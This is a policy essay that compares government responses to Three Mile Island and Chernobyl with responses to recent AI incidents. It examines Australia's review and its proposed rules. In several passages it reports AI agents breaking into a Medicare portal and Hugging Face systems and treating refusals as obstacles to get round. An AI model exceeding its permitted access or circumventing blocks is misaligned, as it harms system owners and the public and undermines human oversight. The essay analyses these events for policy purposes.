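President Jimmy Carter visited Three Mile Island four days after the accident. He had trained as a nuclear officer in the navy and helped to clean up a damaged Canadian reactor in 1952, which gave him the kind of first-hand experience that today's leaders lack with AI. He appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and college president. The commission reported in October that the main problems lay with people, including how companies trained operators and how the regulator thought about safety. The commissioners discussed a halt to new construction permits, but no version won a majority. Carter accepted most of their recommendations and refused to give up nuclear power.

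Some of the reforms went well beyond the valve. The electricity companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants, because they reasoned that an accident at one would damage them all, and operators throughout the country got better training. The regulator also ordered a long series of equipment changes, which made plants under construction slower and more expensive to finish. Critics of nuclear regulation see those changes as overlearning, and they have a case. But American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, so the accident alone cannot explain the industry's decline.

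Sweden reacted more strongly to Three Mile Island, even though the accident happened on another continent. It held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, and all three options on the ballot called for eventually phasing it out. Parliament then set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor, but several are still running. Soviet officials, by contrast, tended to treat Three Mile Island as a failure of capitalist management that had little to teach them, seven years before their own accident at Chernobyl.

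The Chernobyl accident killed about thirty people within months, caused thousands of thyroid cancers and forced the permanent evacuation of whole towns. Governments still drew different conclusions from it. Italy closed its reactors, while France went on building more. The official account of the causes also changed. In August 1986, the Soviet delegation told foreign experts in Vienna that the operators were mostly to blame. In 1992, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their first report and put much more weight on the reactor's design and on a poor attitude to safety throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. For six years, anyone who relied on the first report had learned mainly about careless operators, because the evidence came from the country that ran the reactor.

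Sweden voted to phase out nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident, which hurt almost no one, while France kept its reactors after Chernobyl, which contaminated much of Europe. Governments' existing views on nuclear power and the other energy sources available to them probably mattered as much as the size of the accident. Two accidents can't establish a rule, but these count against the idea that governments underreact to small harms and overreact to large ones.

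They also suggest that an accident that does little harm can be a good occasion for learning. Kemeny's commission had six months, the power to compel witnesses and a wrecked reactor to examine, and it did not have to work in the aftermath of mass deaths. Whether the AI incidents offer the same chance depends on who can see the evidence. Nearly everything publicly known about the Hugging Face intrusion and the Medicare breach comes from OpenAI, its victims or documents about what OpenAI told those victims, and a company has some of the same reasons as the Soviet delegation to prefer one explanation to another. Anthropic at least blamed its models as well as its settings, and planned to have an outside evaluator, METR, review the incidents.

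### Both mistakes at once

A government can overlearn about one risk while underlearning about another, or do both about different parts of the same event. Australia could end up with strict rules for reporting cyber breaches, with deadlines set in hours, but few rules on what companies may do with agents that nobody outside has tested. It could also respond harshly to OpenAI's delay and pay too little attention to the government's own. Services Australia found the email in a daily check of an inbox, and several of the bodies meant to handle such an event, including the AI Safety Institute, heard about it only when the prime minister's office did.

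The officials who carried out the government's review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, did not make that mistake. Their *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate, but also that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and not for novel incidents of this kind. Officials responding to the incident were unsure how new it was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. The review recommends considering compulsory reporting of AI safety problems, "including but not limited to" misbehaving agents, and warns that AI will change hazards other than cyber attacks.

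Marles offered a narrower lesson when he summarised the review as good news about Australian security. Ministers and officials drew different lessons from the same document, and the law will depend on whose lesson Parliament follows.

### How to tell overlearning from underlearning

One way to judge what leaders have learned from an incident is whether new rules address its causes or only the setting where it happened. Disconnecting tests from the internet is a sensible precaution, and the UK institute no longer connects its cyber tests by default, but this changes only the setting. Companies sell agents for customers to connect to real systems. If part of the cause is that a model treats a refusal as an obstacle to get round, it will do the same in those systems.

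The Australian plans look mixed by this standard.

| Measure | What it would address | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid notification | The four weeks or more when OpenAI knew and Australia did not | The weeks before the company noticed anything |
| Mandatory security rules | Weak barriers around a test | A model that has internet access on purpose |
| Independent checks of models | How a model behaves when something blocks its task | Internal models, if the checks cover only products on sale |
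| "Failure to prevent" offence | A company's incentive to look for trouble early | Companies that Australian courts cannot easily reach |

Independent checks come closest to addressing the cause, but only if they cover unreleased models. An internal agent breached the Medicare portal, and OpenAI attributes much of the Hugging Face intrusion to an internal research model. A law that applied only once a product went on sale would not have covered either incident.

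Another test, following Levy, is whether leaders' stated beliefs changed along with their policies. *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, 2026) provides a good baseline because Albanese set out his views at the University of Sydney on 15 July, after the breach but before his government knew of it. He was already arguing that Australia should set standards for AI. His main precedent was the country's ban on social media for children, which more than 20 nations had copied or were copying. In the text published by the Prime Minister's office, he called this "proof of what Australia can do, when we back ourselves". A release on his website that month quotes one of his junior ministers as wanting an "enforceable social licence for AI", meaning public acceptance that companies have to earn and can lose.

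Albanese already wanted regulation before the incident, which gave him a better argument for it and perhaps a faster timetable. He may also have learned something about how to regulate, since the content of the plans did change by November to include criminal liability and rapid reporting of cyber incidents.

The social media ban deserves the same scrutiny as any other precedent. Albanese led that policy and regards it as a success, so on Jervis's account it is very likely to influence him. It resembles AI regulation on the surface, because in both cases a middle-sized country confronts large American technology companies. But a social media company has millions of Australian users, and the government can tell it to close their accounts. That option did not exist for the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, because it had no Australian users.

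A leader could also state in advance what would change his mind, which is the test Russell Alexander set in 1976. Albanese might say what record of safe operation would let him relax the rules, and Trump might say what kind of incident would make him accept compulsory testing. A leader who cannot name any such evidence probably did not base his policy on evidence.

### The case for a measured response

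Governments may instead be responding about as strongly as the facts warrant. Known harm is small, and the facts are still changing. Australia first heard of one breached portal, then of four agencies, then of another, and had to correct the date. A law drafted in the last week of September would have been based on incomplete and partly incorrect information. A review followed by legislation in 2027 is closer to Carter's response to Three Mile Island than to Sweden's, though it looks slow.

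Harsh penalties might also lead companies to tell governments less. No one in the Australian government had noticed the breach until OpenAI found it in its own records and reported it, late and to the wrong address. Some Australian experts wanted the company prosecuted, and Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether it had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. If companies that look for their own failures risk a criminal trial, others may search less thoroughly. The PM&C review recognises this problem, since it seeks cooperation with AI companies as well as penalties. Aviation regulators reduce the problem by treating people who promptly report their own errors more leniently than people who hide them.

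The incidents justify some change of mind, more than the harm alone would suggest. As with Khrushchev's rockets, the size of the change should depend on how likely the event would have been if the danger were small. One break-in could be a fluke, but it is much harder to dismiss break-ins by two companies' models, some in misconfigured tests and some in tests that a government had deliberately connected. Leaders could reasonably conclude that current agents sometimes override limits when pursuing a task. The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI is about to escape human control, or that it will be good or bad for jobs, schools or war.

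The main objection to moderation is that it takes too long. Kemeny's commission could take six months because the reactors it was studying would not change in that time. AI companies replace their best models several times a year, and the PM&C review predicts more incidents. Rules that take effect in 2027 will apply to agents more capable than the one that broke into the portal. A government could partly answer this objection by starting with measures it can later undo, such as a temporary reporting requirement or an outside evaluator inside each large laboratory, while it works out permanent ones.

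Even those measures need people to carry them out. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked where the plan provided for staff who could test powerful models and investigate incidents. After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear regulator and the power companies could recruit from the US Navy, which had trained reactor operators for over twenty years. The companies that the new AI regulator would inspect employ most of the people with comparable experience of frontier AI.
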